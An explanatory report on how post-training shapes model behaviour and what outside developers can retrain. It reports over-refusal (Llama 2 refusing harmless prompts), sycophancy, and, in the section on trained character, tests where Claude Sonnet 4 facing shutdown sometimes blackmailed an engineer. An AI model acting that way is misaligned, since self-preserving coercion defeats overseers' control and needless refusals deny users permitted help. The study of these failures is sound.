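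An old test can easily give a deployer false reassurance. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), three recent models scored at or near 0% on SycophancyEval, the test set from the 2023 study. The paper interprets this as a sign that the test has become too easy. One of the three, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted the user's framing in five of ten stories from people whom an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. Ten stories is a tiny sample, but the contrast fits the larger survey in suggesting that current models may hold firm on facts and still side with the user in personal disputes.

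Tests that count changed answers need a control, because a model may change its answer for reasons other than pressure from the user. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) replays each conversation alongside a copy that differs only in the user's message. A deployer can do the same by comparing how often the model changes its answer after "I think that's wrong" and after a neutral request to check the answer.

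### Length and layout

Raters tend to prefer longer answers, which often contain more useful detail, so a reward model can learn to reward length itself. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal et al., 2023) found that much of the gain in reward from RLHF on three open preference datasets came from longer answers. Replacing the reward model with a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement over the SFT model, at least as measured by the study's AI judge.

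AI judges also favour longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo with itself, changing only how much detail the prompt requested. The version told to be concise won 22.9% of comparisons against the standard version, and the version told to be verbose won 64.3%. After a statistical correction for length, the range shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Developers who select training answers with an uncorrected judge will teach their models to write longer answers.

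*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that human raters, AI judges and reward models favour features such as lists, bold text and links. Biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data were enough to give a reward model a marked preference for a format. In a product, this shows up as bullet points in a condolence message or three paragraphs in reply to a yes-or-no question. Longer replies also keep users waiting, and the deployer usually pays for every extra token.

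### Refusals, including needless ones

A rater judging for safety can easily choose a refusal over a risky answer. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) explains that an earlier Anthropic assistant had become evasive because its raters rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. A model trained this way can also pick up on surface cues and refuse harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk et al., 2023) measures this with 250 of these prompts, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model refused 38% of them outright.

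Much of that came from Meta's default system prompt, which told Llama 2 at length to be safe, rather than from the model's weights. Without the prompt, outright refusals fell by more than half, to 14%. A deployer who blamed preference training for all the refusals would have begun an expensive repair without first trying the simpler fix of deleting the prompt.

Newer evidence also suggests that some behaviour comes mainly from the stages before preference training. In 2026 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind applied SFT, using Gemini's usual data, to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pre-trained, then compared them with the released models. The two sets behaved very similarly on tests of needless refusal, unsafe answers and cheating on a programming task, so the later stages had added little. The team had expected otherwise, and it limits the finding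 to Gemini.

Preference training can still matter, even for Gemini. Developers often use earlier models to write SFT answers, and an answer written by a preference-trained model reflects that model's habits. Raters' choices for one generation of models can thus influence the next through SFT. The experiment shows which stage put the behaviour into these models, but not where the behaviour first arose.

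Needless refusals are most common in fields where ordinary work uses alarming words, such as medicine, security and criminal law. A single refusal rate does not show this, because a model can refuse almost nothing in general conversation and still refuse to tell a nurse what dose of a drug is lethal.

### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the base and post-trained models on a set of multiple-choice questions, using the probability each model assigned to its chosen option. The average gap between probability and accuracy was 0.7 percentage points for the base model and 7.4 for the post-trained model. The comparison is old and covers post-training as a whole, but few developers have published one this direct for a leading model.

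The model's wording can be overconfident too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined preference datasets and found that raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar bias in reward models, which gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of their quality.

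Training on automatically checked answers can make a model overconfident even when no human rates its responses. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing an answer correctly. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, guessing scores 0.2 on average and "I don't know" always scores 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks score models this way, so developers who optimise for them encourage guessing. Adding preference data that rewards admitting uncertainty won't help much if a later training stage keeps rewarding guesses.

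Poor calibration is most serious where software acts on the model's confidence, for example by sending only doubtful insurance claims to a person. Token probabilities from a post-trained model are an unreliable basis for such a rule unless the deployer has checked them against outcomes. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number can work better. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that this often halved the calibration error of models trained with RLHF. The deployer still needs to check the stated numbers on the product's own questions.

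### A narrower range of answers

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT and RLHF versions of the same models on summarisation and instruction-following. The RLHF versions performed better on prompts unlike those in training, but their answers to any one prompt varied much less. This trade-off may well suit customer support, where two customers with the same question should get the same answer, but it is a poor one for brainstorming, fiction or synthetic data.

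In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues trace part of the loss to raters' taste for the familiar. Between two answers of equal correctness, raters tended to choose the one that a base model found more probable. If a reward contains such a bonus, $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is now the reward without the bonus. With $\alpha$ equal to $\beta$, an answer that was twice as common as an equally good rival becomes four times as common. With $\alpha$ at five times $\beta$, it becomes 64 times as common. The starting model's favourite answer crowds out the rest even though no rater thinks it is better on the merits.

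The team's remedy is to ask the model for several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. On the team's measure, the base model behind Tülu 3 70B scored about 45% for diversity. With direct requests, diversity fell to 21% after SFT and 11% after DPO, while the new prompt kept it at around 30%. SFT therefore caused the larger drop, and users could still recover much of the lost variety by changing the prompt.

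Switching to another company's model may not restore the variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. Across a range of open-ended prompts, the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%. The study didn't isolate a cause, and shared web data, training on one another's output and similar preference data could all contribute. The study is therefore weaker evidence that preference training reduces variety than comparisons between checkpoints of one model.

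### Values and political lean

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) reports how nine models answered about 1,500 questions from American opinion surveys. The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, wealthier and better-educated people. Those models had also been through supervised fine-tuning, so the study doesn't show that RLHF caused the difference, though many readers took it that way.

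Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, separated the stages. They trained four base models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters and tested saved checkpoints on 550 questions about 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. (Two of the authors checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.)

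The choice of SFT data made a large difference to the model's political stance. On immigration, the smaller Llama 3 model became 38 percentage points more neutral after SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Most of that change came in the first tenth of training. After SFT on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, the same model became 15 points more supportive and barely more neutral. Both shifts were in line with the data, as 72% of the relevant samples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to change their political stances.

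Preference training on two popular datasets then changed much less. The paper describes the further drift as minimal, which is fair for DPO, where no shift in the published comparison exceeded 13 points, but less fair for the other two algorithms. Support for action on climate change rose by 20 points under PPO and by 27 under SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model. Still, the datasets provided little signal for changing the model's positions, because the preferred and rejected answers took similar positions and differed mostly in verbosity, tone or style.

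The team tested that explanation by building 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the supportive answer was preferred, DPO raised the model's support for immigration by 53 points. PPO hardly changed it, probably because the KL penalty kept the model close to the SFT model, and a weaker penalty allowed more drift. So preference training can change a model's values if the answers in each pair express different values. For an outside developer, the more immediate risk is an ordinary SFT dataset with a political slant that nobody has checked for.

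A model's values can also change when a deployer upgrades to a new version. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) compares 300,000 real conversations on four scales, including one from emotional warmth to rigour. Anthropic notes that each model reflects a slightly different approach to character training, along with many other fine-tuning decisions. Deployers whose product serves several languages need to run their own comparison in each one.

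### How far trained character carries over

Preference data covers a limited range of situations, and deployers constantly put models into new ones. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of the training against harmful behaviour used chats without tools. In fictional tests that gave the model tools, a goal and a threat of being shut down, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the safety training did not adequately cover such situations, so the model fell back on expectations about AI from its pre-training text. In one of these scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Many deployers rename the assistant, so they should test it under the new name.

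Across three scenarios, Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 very similar scenarios, in all of which the assistant behaved well, only reduced this to 15%. Training on answers rewritten so that the assistant also reasoned about its ethics reduced the rate to 3%, and a larger set of such answers reduced it to about 1%.

A much smaller dataset did equally well. It contained 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. The assistant had no tools and no dilemma of its own, yet the training carried over to scenarios where it had both. The model trained on it also did best on a broader automated audit, where training on near-copies of the test made little difference. The quality of the advice mattered, because misbehaviour rose to 19% when the team skipped the step in which Claude revised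 each answer against its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave).

Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from Anthropic's interpretability team, gave a less hopeful account. It says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues were reporting the best of many datasets, on older models and a few kinds of scenario, and their first attempt failed in the way Lindsey describes. They also found that a model gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what it believed itself, a gap that persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. Developers therefore can't assume that alignment training will transfer well, although it can.

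A model's earlier training also affects the result. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the models' intended behaviour before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which documents they had seen. An outside developer who fine-tunes a different model on a dataset that worked before may therefore get a different character.

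Unwanted habits can spread further than intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes models that kept putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in its responses as in others. A reward meant to encourage that personality had given higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

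OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions of goblins became more common under that prompt during training, they increased in nearly the same proportion without it. Some of the affected answers then ended up in SFT data. GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy option, mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor did. Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to search for, but a habit such as unearned praise, which is harmful and hard to search for, could spread the same way.

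### Finding the source of an unwanted behaviour

Suppose a pharmacy's AI assistant refuses to tell customers the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, which is printed on every packet. Before changing anything, the deployer should collect a few dozen questions that trigger the refusal and some similar ones that don't. Answers vary from run to run, so one good reply after a change is weak evidence that the change worked. The deployer should therefore run each question several times and record the refusal rate, model version and settings. The checks then go from those that take the least work to those that take the most.

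1. **Rerun without the system prompt.** If the refusals stop, restore the prompt a few lines at a time until they return. The cause may be an instruction such as "never give medical advice". Use the provider's programming interface for this, because a consumer app may add instructions of its own. OpenAI's coding tool Codex, for example, came with an instruction that suppressed goblins.

2. **Rule out external filters.** Many services run a separate classifier that blocks a request or replaces an answer. Identical wording every time, an unusually fast reply or a flag in the response data all suggest a filter. If the weights are available, the deployer can run the model without the service around it. Otherwise the provider may have to confirm what happened.

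3. **Check whether the provider changed the model.** Run the same questions on an earlier dated version, or compare the answers with stored ones. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in its first year, and did not proactively announce the sycophantic one. If an update is to blame, staying on the older version buys time, though providers eventually retire old versions.

4. **Compare with the base model, if there is one.** A base model may simply continue a list of questions, so give it a short transcript with a few example answers on unrelated subjects. If it refuses too, the habit was there before post-training. If it answers, post-training introduced the refusal or made it more common. Ai2 also publishes checkpoints from between the stages of Tülu 3, which lets a developer separate SFT from DPO. Most closed models offer no such comparison, and the origin then remains a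 guess.

It makes sense to choose between prompting and fine-tuning only after these checks. A prompt is quick to write and easy to withdraw, and it can change behaviour that came from training. The pharmacy's prompt could state that staff have approved dosage information from the packet. Prompts also handle many length and layout problems, and asking for several candidates restores some variety. To reduce sycophancy, a deployer can have the assistant assess a plan without telling it that the plan is the user's.

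Fine-tuning is worth considering when a good prompt still fails too often on questions that the deployer didn't use while writing it, or when the wanted behaviour is easier to demonstrate than to describe. Knowing where an unwanted behaviour comes from helps in choosing data but does not guarantee a fix. In a follow-up to its Gemini experiment, Google DeepMind reports that removing examples of an unwanted trait from the SFT data often works surprisingly poorly. Outside developers can't try that on a model whose SFT data is secret, so they have to train against the behaviour with new examples.

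Those examples should cover more than the recorded failures. If the pharmacy trains only on questions about paracetamol, it may fix those refusals but leave the ones about ibuprofen in place. It should keep some medicines and some other kinds of request out of the training data to test whether the change carries over to them. The examples should also include questions that the assistant should still refuse, because otherwise it could learn to answer everything.

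## What outside developers can obtain and retrain

The pharmacy can use its own examples to train the assistant not to refuse needlessly. Suppose this works, but the assistant also starts agreeing with customers who have misread a label. Going back to the released weights would fix that but bring back the refusals. To correct the new fault and keep the improvement, the pharmacy would have to repeat part of the original preference training, and it can usually obtain very little of what that requires.

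### What a rebuild requires

To redo preference training, a developer starts from weights that haven't been through it, either the base model or a checkpoint saved after SFT. The developer also needs prompts that resemble real use. If none of them ask about medicines, the pharmacy's model gets no direct preference training on the questions its customers will ask. Finally, the developer needs comparisons between answers to those prompts, along with the instructions the raters followed, because raters told to put helpfulness first may prefer a different answer from raters told to put caution first.

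The developer also needs a reward model, the training code and its settings, and the evaluation sets the original team used to decide when a model was good enough to release.

The table shows what developers usually release, though some companies release more and others less. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but customers can use a closed model only through a provider's service.

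| Input | Closed model | Open weights, post-trained only | Open weights with a base checkpoint | OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | No | No | Yes | Yes (for Tülu 3, Meta's Llama 3.1) |
| Prompts | No | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes |
| Comparisons | No | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes, mostly made by models |
| Rater instructions | No, though some companies publish the behaviour they want | Rarely | Rarely | Few human raters took part |
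| Reward model | No | Rarely | Rarely | Not needed for DPO |
| Training code | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Evaluation sets | Public benchmarks only | Mostly public benchmarks | Mostly public benchmarks | Yes |

Ai2 comes closest to releasing everything. Its November 2025 announcement, *Olmo 3*, describes a release of the entire "model flow", which lets users trace the model back to its training data. But in the Interconnects conversation, Lambert says that the SFT data for Olmo 3 came largely from Alibaba's Qwen models and from DeepSeek's models. A developer can therefore trace a habit of Olmo 3 to a training example without learning why the model that generated the example had that habit.

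Ai2 ranked the answers in each preference pair by the size of the model that wrote them, so no rater judged them and no rater instructions exist. An outside developer can repeat this step exactly but can't learn from the pairs what people preferred.

### Base checkpoints in current releases

A base checkpoint can become available days after the post-trained model. The Chinese company Ant released the post-trained weights of Ling-3.0-flash on 7 August 2026 and of the smaller Ling-3.0-tiny four days later. 智东西's *开发者要基座模型，蚂蚁真给了！6大训练关键节点同步开源* (2026) reports that Ant added base versions of both on 20 August. Each model now has a checkpoint from pre-training, one from mid-training and a final base version made by averaging several checkpoints. Ant trained both models the same way, so a developer can test an idea on tiny, which has 7.9 billion parameters, before paying to try it on flash, which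 has 124 billion.

None of those six checkpoints was saved partway through post-training. An outside developer can compare Ling before and after post-training, but can't separate the effect of SFT from that of preference training. Tülu 3's intermediate checkpoints make that separation possible.

Some of the most open releases contain no post-training. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) describes a base model with about nine billion parameters that the OpenEuroLLM consortium announced on 2 December. The consortium released code, training logs, earlier checkpoints and the data for the main phase, and is still preparing the data for the final phase. Two days earlier, Ai2 had released five fully open base models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, which Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing Olmicro*, recommends for research on modest hardware.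 Both releases suit developers who want to do all the post-training themselves, but don't help those who want to repair someone else's.

According to Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, Reflection AI published its post-training recipes along with the weights of its model Beam. A recipe spares a developer many failed experiments, but the developer still needs prompts and judgements to run it.

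Choosing a well-documented model can mean accepting a weaker one. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo, the open-weight model it released on 1 December, with its rivals. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9, Ergo 74.2 and Beam 42.0. Nemotron 3 Ultra, which NVIDIA released with many of its datasets, scored 3.7. The gap was far smaller on GDPval-AA, which tests professional work: Ergo scored 86.2, Beam 81.9 and Nemotron 3 Ultra 78.7. Amazon ran both tests itself and wants people to use Ergo. Still, the results suggest that a hospital group summarising notes would lose much less performance by choosing a documented model than a company building a coding agent would.

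### How openly developers describe post-training data

Developers describe their methods much more readily than they release their data. Feuer (2026) writes in *Post-Training in the Open* that very little high-quality data for reinforcement learning is public, and that other new laboratories buy closed datasets from brokers. Feuer works on post-training for Marin, an open project that has made everything needed to reproduce its 67-billion-parameter model, Snowball, public on GitHub and the chat service Discord. By Marin's own evaluation policy, Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Other laboratories' closed data probably explains some of that gap, and their larger engineering teams may also contribute.

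Published methods can also give outside developers contradictory advice. Timbers points out that the reports on two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, both recommend changing the sampling temperature (which controls how random the model's answers are) during reinforcement learning. One recommends starting high and finishing low, and the other recommends the reverse. Each schedule may suit its own model and data, but nobody outside the two companies can check that without the data.

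Even a generous release can leave out models that outside developers need. When Lambert and Timbers spoke, NVIDIA had published many datasets for Nemotron 3 Ultra but not the specialist teacher models, including the one for chat. Without the teachers, an outside developer can study the data but can't repeat the merge that put the chat behaviour into the released model. Lambert has asked NVIDIA to release some of the teachers.

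Post-training wouldn't be easy even with full disclosure. Lambert says companies and nonprofits ask him for advice on it, but he doesn't know how to give it without spending about twenty hours a week on the details of their recipes.

### OpenAI winds down fine-tuning

A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service avoids most of this work. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains and runs a private version of the model. The customer never holds the weights, so it loses the tuned model if the provider withdraws it.

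OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in three steps, according to its *Deprecations* page. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it also stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to start a new job. Tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

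For many customers, that protection does not last long. OpenAI scheduled the tuned versions of babbage-002, davinci-002, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini to shut down on 23 October 2026. The loss of o4-mini matters because it was the only model that customers could train with rewards from their own grader, according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*. OpenAI also screened the training data before any such job could run, so customers were never free to train whatever behaviour they liked.

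OpenAI will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027 and shut down their tuned versions the same day. A customer who tunes one of them just before the January deadline for tuning will have the result for little more than a week. OpenAI says it may sell some developers dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model, but they have to arrange this with its sales team.

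Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that these customers will have no other OpenAI model to retrain on, and that OpenAI gave them three months' notice, although its policy promises at least six for generally available models. In a forum thread titled *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer had asked whether the money spent on tuning GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted, and another had predicted six months' notice. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but customers can't transfer their tuning to it.

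OpenAI explained the closure in an email to developers, quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, saying that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones. "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster," it wrote, and fewer uses require fine-tuning. Only a year earlier, OpenAI's advice to businesses had compared fine-tuning to a tailored suit. One customer, in the thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, thought the closure might be a way to save money, and another blamed a shortage of computing power, but neither had evidence.

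The stated reason is plausible for the jobs it covers. Many companies fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to produce a fixed format, and a current model can do that from a prompt. The reason is less convincing for behaviors that a good prompt doesn't change. Sawers reports that Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes AI monitoring tools, thinks a few companies, such as the coding firm Cursor, now train models more than ever. Voss thinks everyone else improves the prompts, tools and tests around a model without retraining it.

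### Gemini, Claude and Amazon's Nova

Two of OpenAI's main rivals still allow some hosted fine-tuning. Sawers reported in May 2026 that business customers could tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI, and Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's equivalent. Sawers does not say which versions, and a service may offer only old ones. The newest models OpenAI let customers tune, for example, dated from April 2025. Before collecting any data, a developer should ask Google or Amazon which versions customers can tune, by which methods, and when each version will be retired.

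Amazon sells much deeper access to its own Nova models through Nova Forge. Its cloud business, AWS, argues in *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning come too late in a model's development to teach it a specialised field well. Customers can therefore start from a pre-trained, mid-trained or post-trained checkpoint. This is a sales argument, but the offer is unusual because customers of closed models seldom get any checkpoint except the finished one.

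According to AWS's *Supervised Fine-Tuning*, customers can fine-tune three first-generation Nova models (Micro, Lite and Pro) and one second-generation model, Nova 2 Lite. In both generations, training to follow instructions and behave safely comes only in the last stage. A customer therefore gets either all of Amazon's post-training or none of it, and can't start from a checkpoint that has had supervised fine-tuning but not the later steps.

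Few organisations could make full use of the earliest checkpoints. AWS recommends them for customers with at least 100 billion tokens of raw text, and a later checkpoint for those with a billion or more. A thousand examples can be enough to start SFT. The customer also has to rent at least four large GPU machines, or six for Nova Pro.

Nova Forge also lets customers blend their examples with those that Amazon used to train Nova, choosing the proportions by category, such as chat, code or translation. AWS says that blending reduces the loss of earlier abilities. In one sample configuration for the first-generation models, half of the mix comes from the customer. Amazon's half is 51% chat, 13% instruction-following and only 1% "responsible AI", the category that covers safety, so that category makes up 0.5% of the whole mix. A customer who starts from a checkpoint without safety training has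 reason to choose that percentage deliberately instead of copying it.

At this stage, Amazon contributes example answers, not comparisons, so it passes on its preferences only as far as the answers show them. AWS's *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs* says customers who want their own preference step can run DPO, or reinforcement learning with rewards from their own systems. These customers have to supply the judgements, which are often the expensive part.

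AWS makes customers responsible for testing their application end to end and deciding whether the result is safe enough. Its filters still moderate a custom model's answers by default. Approved customers of Nova Lite and Pro can relax some of these filters, but not the controls that protect children and privacy.

The evidence that Nova Forge works comes mostly from customers Amazon quotes. GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer, says on AWS's product page that its customised Nova 2 Lite beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 20 percentage points on one measure of function calls. The result is good for a small model on one company's code, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from early checkpoints or data mixing, and Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old.

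### Renting the machines instead

Outside developers can train an open-weight model without owning GPUs. AWS offers paid training for Ergo and for models such as Gemma, Nemotron and Qwen. Customers can use its ready-made recipes for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, or write their own training loop. The trained models stay in the customer's account.

Tinker, a service from the company Thinking Machines, trains LoRA adapters for open-weight models. The customer chooses the data and the objective and writes the training loop on an ordinary computer, while Thinking Machines does the heavy computation on its own GPUs. The company's research blog, *Connectionism*, has covered both LoRA and on-policy distillation.

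Renting a training service gives developers the machines and much of the code, but they still need prompts from real users, comparisons and a reward model that fits the product. It also reduces the risk of depending on one provider, which OpenAI's customers ran into, because the underlying model remains available elsewhere. A developer who downloads the trained adapter can run it with another provider if the first one closes.

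### What each level of access allows

The levels below run from least to most control. From the fourth row on, each level also allows everything in the rows above it, except using Amazon's data.

| Access | Example | What the developer can change | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | OpenAI's GPT-6 models | Instructions, examples in the prompt, documents and tools | Habits that survive a good prompt |
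| Hosted fine-tuning | Gemini on Vertex AI, Claude on Bedrock | Format, tone and task behaviour, by the methods the provider allows | The starting checkpoint, and any use after the provider retires the model |
| Hosted training from early checkpoints | Nova Forge | The stage at which training starts, the share of Amazon's data, the rewards | Any checkpoint between SFT and the finished model |
| Open weights, post-trained only | Ling-3.0-flash before 20 August 2026 | Every weight, by any method, with no retirement date | The model as it was before preference training |
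| Open weights with a base checkpoint | Ling-3.0 today, Nemotron 3.5 | The whole of post-training, using the developer's own data | An exact repeat of the original post-training |
| Fully open | OLMo 3, Tülu 3 | One ingredient of the original recipe at a time, with the rest unchanged | The preference training of the outside models that wrote some of the data |

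## Starting from the base model or the post-trained model

When a release includes both a base checkpoint and a post-trained one (usually with "Instruct" or "Chat" in its name), an outside developer can train either. The developer can also train the base model and then restore the original post-training by adding and subtracting weights, which requires no preference data.

### What each checkpoint offers

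The base model learned from ordinary text, so a developer can continue its pre-training on manuals, reports or news articles. This adds knowledge of the field, but the developer still has to teach the model how to answer users, including when to stop and what to refuse. The post-trained model already behaves like an assistant, but further training can damage that behaviour.

The available data often determines which model to start from. Raw documents favour the base model. Fleshman and Van Durme (2024) point out in *RE-Adapt* that most of the text organisations have is unlabelled, while a post-trained model is tuned to respond to questions and instructions. Comparisons between answers favour the post-trained model, or an SFT checkpoint if there is one, because raters need two reasonable answers to choose between and a base model often fails to produce them.

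Either checkpoint can be fine-tuned on example answers, so the number of examples matters more. A few hundred or a few thousand can teach a task but can't replace the original post-training. LIMA's 1,000 examples, for instance, didn't reliably teach refusals. *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge* (2025) calls starting from a base model impractical and unnecessary when a good post-trained one is available, and reports a gain of more than 15 percentage points from fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. It also advises against starting from a reasoning model, on the grounds that heavy reinforcement learning leaves less room for further adaptation, but this advice is based on only one technical field.

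Starting from the base model makes sense for a developer with a great deal of text, a large and varied set of example answers, and its own comparisons. Even a team that does its own instruction tuning may want some of the original post-training back. *Soro* (2026), which describes a chatbot for Tajik, continued pre-training on Tajik text and then fine-tuned on its own instruction data for 9,000 to 10,000 steps. At both model sizes, the best results came from averaging the finished weights with those of Google's post-trained Gemma 3, at about 80% Soro to 20% Gemma, which helped recover general abilities.

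### Adding and subtracting weights

Many organisations have plenty of documents and few example answers. They would like to train on the documents as they are and still end up with an assistant. If both checkpoints are available, they can do it in three steps:

1. Subtract every base weight from the matching post-trained weight. The result is the post-training difference.
2. Train the base model on the documents.
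3. Add the post-training difference to the newly trained weights.

Suppose one weight is 1.00 in the base model and 1.20 in the post-trained model, and training on the documents moves it from 1.00 to 1.05. Adding the post-training difference to the adapted base gives

$$1.05 + (1.20 - 1.00) = 1.25$$

The developer could instead take what the base model learned from the documents and add that to the post-trained model:

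$$1.20 + (1.05 - 1.00) = 1.25$$

A developer can fine-tune the base model and then add the weight changes from post-training, or add the weight changes from fine-tuning the base model to the post-trained model. Both orders give the same weights, so methods published under different names often produce identical models. The second order is more convenient with LoRA, because the developer can train an adapter on the base model and load it onto the post-trained one.

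Either difference can also go in at less than full strength. With $\alpha$ for the domain difference and $\beta$ for the post-training difference, the combined weights are

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{domain}} - \theta_{\text{base}}) + \beta\,(\theta_{\text{post}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

In the example, setting $\alpha$ to 0.3 and $\beta$ to 1 gives 1.215. With these settings, the model keeps all of its post-training and takes on less of the new material. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.5 gives 1.15, which keeps the new material but halves the effect of post-training, including its effect on refusals.

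The arithmetic is not guaranteed to produce a working model, because a network's behaviour is not a simple sum of its weights. It helps that the differences are small. *Shadow-FT* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that the base and post-trained weights of Llama 3.1 8B differ by less than 2% on average. It also helps if the two differences point in unrelated directions, so that neither undoes the other. *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared several post-trained versions of Llama and found almost no overlap in direction between differences from unrelated training data.

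### Restoring an assistant after training on new text

The method began as a way to build chatbots in languages other than English. In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) continued pre-training Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, then added the difference in weights between Meta's chat model and its base. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same Chinese base on about 80,000 example answers written by GPT-4. GPT-4 then graded each model's answers to 80 translated questions. The model with Meta's difference scored 7.03 out of 10, the fine-tuned model scored 6.13, and a model with both scored 7.37.

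The safety results were more striking. On prompts about crime and illegal activity, the fine-tuned model answered unsafely 37.5% of the time, the model with Meta's difference 8%, and the model with both 2.5%. Training Meta's chat model directly on the Chinese text and examples gave 14.5%. Huang and colleagues used other language models as judges throughout, and they had no Chinese RLHF model to compare with. Still, the gap is large, and fine-tuning on the 80,000 examples evidently hadn't produced the refusals that adding Meta's difference did without further training.

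Fleshman and Van Durme tested whether a model can learn facts this way. They trained the base versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on news articles from 2020, then added back the post-training, with both differences at half strength. They asked the models questions about the news, and also asked unrelated general-knowledge questions to check for damage. The table gives the average percentage of the reference answer that appeared in the model's answer.

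| Model and questions | Post-trained, unchanged | Post-trained, trained directly | Base trained, post-training added back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, news | 33 | 38 | 46 |
| Llama 3, unrelated | 46 | 39 | 52 |
| Gemma, news | 20 | 31 | 33 |
| Gemma, unrelated | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Mistral, news | 29 | 36 | 37 |
| Mistral, unrelated | 33 | 27 | 37 |

On the news questions, the method clearly beat direct training only for Llama. On the unrelated questions, direct training lowered Llama's and Mistral's scores by several points, while the weight arithmetic avoided such a loss on all three models. The measure doesn't penalize wrong or irrelevant text around the right words, so it doesn't show whether the answers were otherwise good.

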